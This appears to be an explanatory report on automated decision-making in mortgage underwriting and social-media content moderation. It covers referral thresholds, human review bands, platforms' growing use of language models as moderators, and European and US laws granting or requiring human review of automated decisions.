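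Rising house prices also make a loose cutoff look safer than it is, because a borrower who can't keep up the payments can sell the house and repay the loan. Prices were rising for most of the years that researchers followed the borrowers in Freddie Mac's test. If the software's new limits helped to raise prices, they also helped to produce some of the evidence in their favor.

A cutoff in shared software also affects far more people than one lender's cutoff. When Freddie Mac changes a limit, the change applies to every lender that uses its system. After 1994, house prices in two counties moved together more closely if lenders in both had adopted Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector, even when the lenders were different companies.

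Automation saved less time than its supporters had predicted. The time from application to closing fell by 3.6 days at early Loan Prospector users and 3.0 days at early Desktop Underwriter users, relative to similar lenders that had not adopted either system early. Refusals came 11 and 6 days sooner, respectively. The software could assess the risk in minutes, but people still had to collect the documents, value the house and prepare the closing.

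### Recommendations and decisions in 2018 and 2019

Since 2018, most larger lenders have had to give federal regulators both the underwriting software's recommendation and their own decision. Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version of these records to study almost 9 million applications for standard 30-year fixed-rate loans from 2018 and 2019. Their figures combine Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's systems with that of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures loans to borrowers with small down payments or lower credit scores.

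The systems withheld a recommendation from 6% of applications. This is slightly broader than a caution, because it includes loans that were safe enough but broke some other condition of the programme. Lenders refused 10% of applications. They turned down about 7% of those the software recommended and 60% of those it didn't, which gives roughly these numbers for every 1,000 applications:

| | Lender approved | Lender refused |
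|---|---|---|
| Software recommended the loan | 874 | 66 |
| Software did not recommend it | 24 | 36 |

Lenders departed from the underwriting software's recommendation in about 9% of cases, usually to be stricter. The software had recommended approving nearly two-thirds of the applicants they refused.

Many of these refusals aren't overrides in the usual sense, because the facts changed after the software assessed the application. The lender may have been unable to confirm the applicant's income, or the house may have turned out to be worth less than the agreed price. An underwriter might also approve a loan that the software did not recommend if the applicant had a good explanation for a missed payment.

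The remaining referrals are unevenly distributed by race and ethnicity. The systems did not recommend 14% of applications from Black borrowers, 7% from Hispanic borrowers and 5% from white borrowers. The systems are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but Black applicants' credit scores were about 40 points lower on average, and these applicants tended to have smaller down payments and more debt relative to their income.

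Lenders' own decisions could widen this gap. Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders refused Black applicants 2 percentage points more often than white applicants, after controlling for the software's recommendation and applicants' credit scores, debts, down payments and other details. The difference was about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A study of Boston in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

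Some of the remaining gap seems to come from strict rules that lenders apply to everyone. The lenders strictest with white applicants also had the largest racial gaps, and the most lenient had almost none. In the published version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) conclude that unequal treatment by lenders now matters less than earlier research suggested.

Stricter lenders appear to screen out some bad loans. Among 48 lenders that made government-backed loans, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers who fell 60 days behind within a year, even after the researchers allowed for credit scores, debts and down payments. The records can't show how many of the applicants those lenders refused would have repaid.

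### The referral rate since 2008

Freddie Mac's 2002 referral rates of between 10% and 17% of applications aren't directly comparable with the later figure of 6%. The later figure covers three systems instead of one and is based on a different definition of a referral. It also leaves out the tenth or so of applications that went through none of the three systems, and lenders were very likely to refuse those.

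The market also changed in between. *Underwriting Standards, Loan Products and Performance* (Courchane, Kiefer and Zorn, 2013) describes how subprime lending, which served riskier borrowers at higher rates, virtually disappeared after the mortgage crisis. Some of those borrowers may have applied for ordinary loans instead, which would raise the referral rate, while others may not have applied at all.

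There is better evidence on the limits, and at least one has tightened. Liu, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *Introducing New and Revised Data Points in HMDA*, found that very few of the 2018 loans small enough to be sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a debt-to-income ratio above 50%. Loan Prospector had once accepted a ratio of 72%. The companies presumably had far better data and models by 2018, so this change looks like a decision to take less risk.

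The 2018 loans also bunched at ratios of 43%, 45% and 50%, as happens when lenders adjust applications to fit under a limit. The 43% limit came from a federal rule. Loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy were exempt, but Liu and colleagues suggest that some lenders may have applied the rule to those loans anyway.

Fannie Mae has also changed the factors that Desktop Underwriter considers since the period that Bhutta and colleagues studied. It added rent payments and replaced self-employment income with how much a borrower's income varies. A record of paying rent on time could win approval for someone with a short credit history, while an unsteady income could prevent approval.

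Outsiders can't easily track the referral rate from year to year, because regulators remove the software's result from the public version of the federal data. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Underwriting* (2024) offers subscribers a yearly comparison of applications run through each system, and *Higher Approval Readings From Fannie/Freddie AU Systems* (Bancroft, 2024) reported that approvals rose in 2023. The comparison uses federal data on what lenders did with each application, so it probably measures their final decisions. Approvals can rise without a fall in referrals if underwriters approve more of the referred applications.

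Referrals fell most clearly between the 1995 and 2002 versions of Loan Prospector, while Freddie Mac was accepting borrowers with more debt and charging fees for riskier loans. The limit on debt later became stricter again. The referral rate has probably changed with credit policy at least as much as with the quality of the software, and a fall in house prices or a new government could raise it again.

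### The work left on an accepted loan

An accept depends on the accuracy of the information the lender entered. If an applicant claims to earn $8,000 a month but earns $5,000, the software calculates the risk of a borrower who earns $8,000. Somebody has to compare the application with pay slips, tax returns and bank statements, and confirm that the applicant still has the job.

Lenders once cut back on this work. Hank Cunningham, a former mortgage company president quoted in the Duke memo, says the decline began with the arrival of automated underwriting, when lenders started asking only for the documents the software required. The memo says the systems made lending more efficient but also left openings for the fraud of the 2000s. A low referral rate did not protect against this fraud, because a false income makes a risky loan look safe and keeps it out of the review band.

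The lender has a financial reason to check because Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac can make it buy back a loan it has sold if they find a serious error in the file, perhaps in an audit after closing. Suppose a buyback costs the lender $60,000, because it can resell the loan only at a large discount, and checking an applicant's income costs $150. If the check always finds the problem, it is worth making when the lender would otherwise have to buy back more than one loan in 400. This is the same calculation as the online shop's lower threshold. Because the loss here depends on the error in the file, the lender should check even applicants whom the software considers very unlikely to default.

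Many lenders add stricter rules of their own, known as overlays. Bhutta and colleagues suggest that they do so partly for fear of buybacks and lawsuits, even when the government has guaranteed the loan. A lender might require a higher credit score or more savings than the software does. Lenders can program overlays into their own systems, so applying one needn't involve human judgment. Some of the 66 refusals of recommended loans in the table may therefore have been made automatically by the lender's system.

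Manual work on accepted loans affects borrowers too. In a national survey of recent mortgage borrowers, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to report having to redo paperwork because of processing delays. Lenders often cited unverified information or an incomplete application for the refusals that Bhutta and colleagues could not otherwise explain. Some applicants may have had more complicated finances or received less help from staff.

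Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could remove much of the manual work on accepted loans without improving their default models. If they agreed never to return a loan because of a mistaken income figure that the employer's payroll records had confirmed, lenders would have little reason to pay someone to check the pay slips. The referral rate would stay the same, but people would spend less time on each accepted loan, and the two companies would bear the cost of any errors in the payroll data.

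## Classifier confidence and human review in content moderation

Social networks use a review band much like the online shop's. But unlike a referred mortgage application, where no money is lent until an underwriter decides, a doubtful post often stays visible while it waits for a moderator, so most of the harm may happen before the moderator reads it. This delay affects where platforms should set the thresholds and which posts moderators should see first.

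A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule, such as a ban on nudity. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may let its software remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and it ranks less certain cases for human reviewers. Posts with low scores stay up, and normally nobody checks them unless a user complains.

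According to TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023), only the uploader can see a new video while software checks it. The software removes the most clear-cut violations and sends other suspected violations to human moderators. Moderators also check any video that reaches a certain number of views, even if the software didn't flag it.

### Different thresholds for different rules and languages

As in the shop's formulas, let *L* be the cost of a violation left up, *G* the cost of a wrong removal and *c* the cost of a review. The new element is *w*, the share of the harm from a violation that happens while it waits in the queue. If reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest option when

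*c* / ((1 − *w*)*L*) < *p* < (*G* − *c*) / (*G* + *wL*).

If *G* = 5, *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 20%, the review band for a rule against mild insults (*L* = 2) runs from 0.31 to 0.83. For a rule against terrorist recruitment (*L* = 50), it runs from about 0.01 to 0.30. The platform should therefore remove a suspected recruitment video at a score too low for a suspected insult to be reviewed. Hiding posts until somebody has checked them would reduce *w* to zero and raise the upper threshold to 0.90 for both rules, but it would delay many acceptable posts.

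Each language needs its own threshold because a classifier may be well calibrated in one language and overconfident in another. If a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of a violation in English but only an 80% chance in Maltese, then with a shared cutoff, about 5 of every 100 posts removed at that score will be acceptable in English, compared with 20 in Maltese.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country, which mixes languages in multilingual countries such as Belgium.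 Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether moderation is less accurate in smaller languages. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of the EU's database of moderation decisions, found that automation is associated with faster and more uniform enforcement, and manual review with longer delays and more country-specific decisions.

### Ranking the queue

Facebook's moderators used to read reported posts in the order the reports came in, according to Rappler. By August 2020, according to *How We Review Content*, software was ranking the queue by three factors that Meta still lists: how severe the possible harm is, how quickly people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break the rules.

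Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines total impact as the number of views of violating content times the impact of each view. A moderator can prevent only future views, so the value of reviewing a post is roughly its classifier score times its expected future views times the harm per view. The numbers below are invented.

| Post | Score | Expected further views | Harm per view | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
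| Insult in a small group | 0.80 | 200 | 1 | 160 |
| Possible nudity in a video that is spreading fast | 0.30 | 100,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| Possible call for violence | 0.25 | 4,000 | 50 | 50,000 |

A queue ranked by score alone would put the insult first, although reviewing it would prevent the least harm. A post that went viral last week but no longer gets views belongs near the bottom.

The harm per view is the weakest part of the calculation. Meta acknowledged in 2018 that it couldn't numerically compare the impact of terrorist propaganda and child abuse images, so it sorted harms into categories. Counting views also undervalues a threat aimed at one person, because the threat does its harm once that person sees it.

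A Facebook product manager said that the company, which then had about 15,000 reviewers, expected to automate more decisions on less severe content, especially if it wasn't spreading quickly (VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*). This fits the formula, because a moderator's time is least useful on those posts.

### What platforms count as automated

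Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines the "proactive rate" as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that the company found before any user reported it. Software may detect a post that a moderator then decides on, so people could be making every decision even when the proactive rate is 95%.

Most published figures on automation in content moderation are percentages of removals, not of all posts. Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Even if moderators had decided every removal and checked an equal number of posts that stayed up, more than 98% of items would have had no human review.

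The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database whenever they restrict content, with separate entries for how they detected the problem and how they decided the case. Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million of these statements with the platforms' own transparency reports. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, which the researchers consider implausible because X made them on the day the content appeared.

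### Automated removals and moderator numbers

TikTok's EU figures form the clearest series. The table combines TikTok's own figures, including those in its *Digital Services Act* (2025) and a second summary from that year, with accounts of its reports in Swipe Insight's *TikTok Publishes Third Transparency Report on EU Content Moderation* (2024), Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, Social Media Today (2025) and Social Media Today (2026).

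| Period | Items removed | Removed without human review | EU moderators | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 4 million | – | 6,125 | TikTok |
| October–December 2023 | 13 million | – | 6,287 | TikTok |
| January–June 2024 | 22 million | 80% (videos) | 6,354 | Swipe Insight, Social Media Today |
| July–December 2024 | 18 million | – | 5,807 | TikTok, Social Media Today |
| January–June 2025 | 27.8 million | – | – | TikTok |
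| July–December 2025 | 112 million | 93.8% | 3,674 | Mobile Marketing Reads, Social Media Today |
| January–June 2026 | 104 million | 94.1% | 3,738 | Social Media Today |

The figures for late 2023 and late 2024 cover only content that TikTok removed proactively. The total jumped to 112 million because TikTok counted comments for the first time, which could also explain the rise in automation. If TikTok removed 28 million items other than comments, 80% of them automatically, then removing about 98% of the other 84 million automatically would bring the overall share to 93.8%. The two most recent periods are easier to compare, and the automated share hardly changed between them.

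The fall in staff is much clearer. TikTok had 41% fewer EU moderators in the first half of 2026 than two years earlier, while its EU audience grew from about 150 million to 189 million. The number of moderators per million users fell from roughly 42 to 20.

Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in its March 2026 report to about 5,900 in its August report, according to Social Media Today (2026). The EU database lists none of Meta's decisions as fully automated, so it can't be used to track how automation changed over the same period.

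The conflict between sources is even larger for YouTube, which returned work to human moderators in 2020 after relying more on software. Its transparency report for the second half of 2025 lists 30 million actions that it took on its own initiative against user content under its terms, while the database contains 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube reported far more automation in its transparency report than in the database, so the share of its actions that appears automated depends heavily on the source.

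### Meta's higher threshold since January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company's filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after a user reported them, and the filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking anything down. Zuckerberg described this as a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but fewer innocent people would lose posts. Meta would also more often require multiple reviewers to agree on a removal, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

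The announcement changed both ends of the band. Raising the upper threshold leaves more posts for people to decide, while waiting for user reports takes many minor violations out of the queue. Relying on reports also makes the reporting tools more important. In October 2025, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to give users an easy way to flag illegal content (The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025)).

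Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025 it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States, partly by raising thresholds and switching off systems that made too many errors (Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025)). In August it reported that the reduction was more than 75% (Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025)).

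Social Media Today points out that a platform that removes less will automatically make fewer wrong removals. Worldwide, Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, and its actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million (EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025)). A platform that halved both its removals and the share that were wrong would cut its wrong removals by 75%.

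Precision, the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem. Meta estimates it by having people label samples of removed content, which amounts to a random audit (Meta's *Precision* (2025)). Worldwide precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and around 91% and 92% at the end of June 2026 (Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026)). Meta's rough estimate for December 2024 implies 80–90%, so precision may have improved a lot since then or hardly at all. Averages also hide short failures, such as a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals (Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026)).

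Precision doesn't measure how many violations stayed up. In Facebook's EU figures for late 2025, which Trujillo and colleagues collected, its automated systems had a precision of 96% but a recall of 52%, so they caught about half of the violations. A high removal threshold would produce this combination. Instagram's recall was 73%. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, but a system that removed nothing would be almost as accurate when nearly every post is acceptable. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content, which is so low that the company may have defined automated detection very narrowly.

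Meta mainly measures the violating content its moderation misses by prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. In its first report after the change, Meta wrote that prevalence had stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. But violent content and harassment increased on Facebook (Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*). Violent and graphic content rose from about 0.06% of Facebook views before the change to 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter of 2025, then dipped before reaching 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026.

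The higher threshold doesn't explain all of the increase. Meta attributes the 2025 rise largely to better training for the reviewers who label its samples, and the 2026 rise to world events. The apparent stability elsewhere is also doubtful. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, objects that Meta changed its definition of hate speech at the same time as its enforcement, so a post that once counted toward prevalence may no longer do so.

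An outside count of abusive comments aimed at US lawmakers suggests a much bigger effect. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, threats rose from 1,800 before the change to 7,600 afterwards, and targeted hate rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000. Politics may also have become angrier, and these are totals, not shares of all comments. Meta's figures don't contradict the count, because a few thousand threats would barely change a worldwide average of views.

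### Language models as reviewers

Meta also began using large language models for work that moderators had done. EMARKETER reported that by early 2025 the models were clearing the review queue of posts that probably broke no rules. Later that year, a model beat both the existing software and human review at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities, and Meta announced that it would need less human review.

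In March 2026 Meta set out to use AI models widely and rely less on outside contractors (The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026)). In early tests, the models detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and reduced the error rate by more than 60%. Meta promised that people would still make the riskiest and most complex decisions (TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*).

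By June, language models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and the company planned for them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents the 90% as a share of staff instead. The share of staff replaced could differ greatly from the share of tasks, since the remaining tasks are probably the slowest.

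In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. If moderators get 10% of decisions wrong, the models would get 8.7% wrong, a useful but modest gain. An average can also hide a decline in some languages. Employees told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Insiders also complained to the Financial Times that the company was moving too fast and lacked good measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects the criticism.

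Meta's measure of prevalence may be becoming less reliable. The company credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But in March 2026 it announced that AI would also help to measure prevalence in its next reports. If similar models remove posts and label the samples, a kind of nudity they all fail to recognise will stay up without raising the figure. To rule this out, people would have to label some of the same samples independently.

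Job losses began before the models were in wide use. In 2025, the contractor Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona who moderated content for Meta, citing the end of its contract. The main unions agreed to the terms, but a smaller one, FIST, has asked a court to cancel the redundancies. It calls them retaliation, because more than half of the workers had started legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin (*Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, The Straits Times, 2026). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that dismissed TikTok moderators are also fighting back. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the platforms are moving some of the work elsewhere as well as automating it, so a lost job in Europe doesn't necessarily mean one fewer human reviewer.

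APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) warns that cuts to safety teams are most dangerous in poorer countries, where online abuse that Meta failed to stop has quickly led to persecution offline. European law offers moderators little protection. *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission* explains that the Digital Services Act sets no level of resources for moderation and allows automation if platforms are open about its use and accuracy, although qualified staff must have a role in handling complaints.

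### What appeals reveal about errors

Users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them (European Commission, *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026). The reversal rate doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have done nothing wrong.

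Suppose 5% of removals are mistakes. If 30% of users who wrongly lose a post appeal, and 4% of the others do, then 10,000 removals will lead to 150 justified appeals and 380 unjustified ones. If moderators judged every appeal correctly, they would restore 28% of the appealed posts, or 1.5% of all removed posts. The true error rate of 5% lies between these two published figures, but it can't be calculated from them without information about how often each group appeals.

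TikTok has calculated its moderation error rate in two ways. In September 2023 it used the share of appealed videos and ads that it reinstated, which was about 6%. In its next report it used the share of original decisions, appealed or not, that it overturned, and the rate fell to 1.4% (TikTok). The second report also covered more kinds of automated action, but the change in definition alone could explain the drop if users appealed a little under a quarter of decisions.

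TikTok's reported accuracy had reached 99.2% by the first half of 2025. For the second half, TikTok reported that 97.6% of automated decisions were correct, which matches the precision that Trujillo and colleagues found in the company's new EU report. That report put accuracy at 91.8%. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the software got worse, because "accuracy" now also counts missed violations as errors.

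Outside dispute-settlement bodies reverse decisions more often. In the first half of 2025, they overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Only about 1,800 disputes reached them, and the users who persist probably have unusually strong cases. The reversal rate also depends on whether it includes cases closed without a ruling. Of 59 TikTok disputes that closed in late 2024, the outside bodies disagreed with TikTok in 17, agreed in 13 and ended 29 without a formal decision, so TikTok lost 29% of all closed cases, or 57% of those with a ruling.

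A scammer whose post stays up won't appeal. Users who report illegal content to TikTok can challenge its refusal to act, but this only helps when someone has noticed the post and recognised the problem. After Meta raised its removal threshold, appeals could have fallen even if many more violations were getting through, and the drop could have been mistaken for progress.

### Fewer doubtful posts or fewer people

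At Meta, software seems to have replaced people in reviewing posts within the band of uncertain classifier scores more than it has narrowed that band. Language models took over half of review requests, which would otherwise have gone to people. The classifiers that pick out doubtful posts could keep the same thresholds while people review half as many posts. If a language model then passes its own uncertain cases to moderators, they work in a smaller band inside the original one.

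Cheaper reviewers should widen the outer band. In the terrorism example, cutting the cost of a review from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the lower threshold from about 0.01 to 0.001, which makes it worth checking many posts that moderators never had time for. Meta's claim that it is finding more violations is consistent with this.

The evidence on TikTok is less clear. People made roughly 4.4 million removals in the first half of 2024, assuming the 80% automation rate for videos applied to all content, and 6.1 million in the first half of 2026. The later figure includes comments, which take less time to check than videos, but it doesn't suggest that moderators have run out of doubtful cases. With 41% fewer staff, they may be working faster or checking fewer posts that turn out to be acceptable, which removal figures don't include. TikTok could settle this by publishing how many posts its software refers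 for review and how many of those a person decides.

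## Legal rights to human review and how much review they require

EU law requires platforms to involve qualified staff in handling complaints, however many moderators they dismiss. Other laws in Europe and the United States set minimum levels of human involvement for lenders, employers and insurers. Companies must meet these requirements even if software would be cheaper or more accurate, so the laws could keep people involved after the business reasons for doing so have gone.

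Legislators have used three designs:

- A ban with exceptions stops a company from leaving certain decisions to software unless an exception applies.
- A right on request lets software decide, but the person affected can ask for somebody to reconsider.
- A duty to involve a person requires an employee to make or confirm the decision before it takes effect, whether or not anyone asks.

### Europe's ban and the SCHUFA ruling

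Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are online recruitment without human involvement and the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing to sell someone a $240 camera lens probably does not have a significant enough effect to qualify.

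The ban does not apply if the automatic decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A lender relying on either can therefore refuse applicants automatically and reconsider only those who ask.

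A company could try to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the EU made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

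The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that had asked for the ruling said a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. The judges wanted to close a gap in which the bureau would owe the applicant nothing because it made no decision, while the lender could not explain a score it had bought. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

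Whether software makes a decision therefore depends on what people do with its output. In the US mortgage data for 2018 and 2019, lenders approved 40% of the applications that the software did not recommend. A European lender with that record could plausibly argue that its staff made the decisions. In response to the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own.

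### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to decisions made by software with a list of conditions under which software may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

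The Commission also wanted the contract exception to apply even if a person could have made the decision, which matters more than the change of structure. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 treat automation as necessary only if no less intrusive method would work as well. Since a person can judge most loan applications, a lender can't safely rely on the contract exception today. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could rely on it and would owe human review only to applicants who asked for it.

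National governments in the Council of the EU removed the proposal to weaken Article 22 from their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. An explanatory note to the second draft, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), shows that they had restored part of the proposal by April. The article would remain a prohibition, but a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) would state that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could make it instead. The June draft mandate, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept this recital.

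Governments were supposed to agree on a position that month, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, as AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports. They reached agreement on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has settled its own position.

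A draft report by two of Parliament's committees largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that Parliament's political camps were still far apart on the package in early October. The 2018 wording therefore remains in force.

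### Laws that grant review on request

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, which apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Most companies may now leave significant decisions to software if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention on request and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

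The EU has added a broader right for credit applicants. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can ask a person for an explanation, give their own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The right isn't limited to "solely" automated decisions, so a lender can't avoid it by having an underwriter sign every refusal. The lender must also tell rejected applicants about this right.

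The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform may not decide them solely by automated means. Supervision is less demanding than review, and the act does not require anyone to read every complaint in full. These rules have applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024, although small companies are exempt.

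In May 2026 Colorado replaced a law on "high-risk" AI with a narrower one, SB26-189. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

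After an unfavourable decision, a company has 30 days to describe the automated tool's role in plain language, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The consumer can correct factual errors in the data and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but the company has to provide the review only where commercially reasonable, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Consumers can't sue, and the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

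The attorney general must adopt rules on the 30-day disclosures by the day the law takes effect. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed draft rules on 11 August that also set out requirements for human review. How much the Colorado right does in practice will depend heavily on how the attorney general interprets "commercially reasonable", because a company could argue that reviewing a small decision costs more than the decision is worth.

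### Laws that require a person before the decision

California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If employers rely primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result using relevant supporting information, as Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says these employers must also notify workers and give them access to data. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

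Suppose warehouse software flags a packer as too slow and recommends dismissal. A manager who looks only at the software's report adds no information. To try to corroborate it, she might check the shift records and find that the packer's scanner was broken for two days. The duty to corroborate applies only when an employer relies primarily on the software's output, so employers have a reason to describe the software as one factor among several.

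*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the measure the first of its kind in the United States. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

Since January 2025, California has allowed only doctors and other qualified health professionals to deny care under health insurance on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. In the EU, the Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a driver's or courier's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

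### How many cases each design sends to people

The number of reviews under a right on request is

reviews = *N* × *a* × *r*,

where *N* is the number of decisions, *a* the share that are adverse and *r* the share of people with an adverse decision who ask for review. Suppose a lender makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, refuses 10% of applicants and hears from 2% of those it refuses. The figures are illustrative, as is the assumption below that each review takes half an hour and an employee works 1,600 hours a year.

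| Legal design | Cases a person must examine | Share of decisions | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on request | 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| Duty to involve a person in every refusal | 100,000 | 10% | 31 |
| Ban with no exception available | 1,000,000 | 100% | 313 |

For the same lender, the amount of review required differs by a factor of up to 500 between the designs, far more than any plausible change in *r*. Under a right to review on request, the lender's automation rate would still be 100%.

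The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish how many people use their Article 22 rights, so *r* has to be estimated from data on other systems. There were 165 million appeals in the Digital Services Act's first two years, or about 41 million per half-year. That is 6.5% of the 630 million statements that Trujillo and colleagues examined for late 2025. The true rate is probably lower, because the statements came from only eight platforms and YouTube reported far fewer statements than it should have.

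Appeal rates vary more widely in US health insurance. KFF, a health policy research group, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023 under plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. In private Medicare plans, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance. These figures cover all denials, whether software or staff made them. A patient who still needs treatment has more reason to appeal than one disputing a bill, and often has a doctor's help. At an appeal rate of 11.7%, the lender would have 11,700 cases to review, only 1.2% of its decisions.

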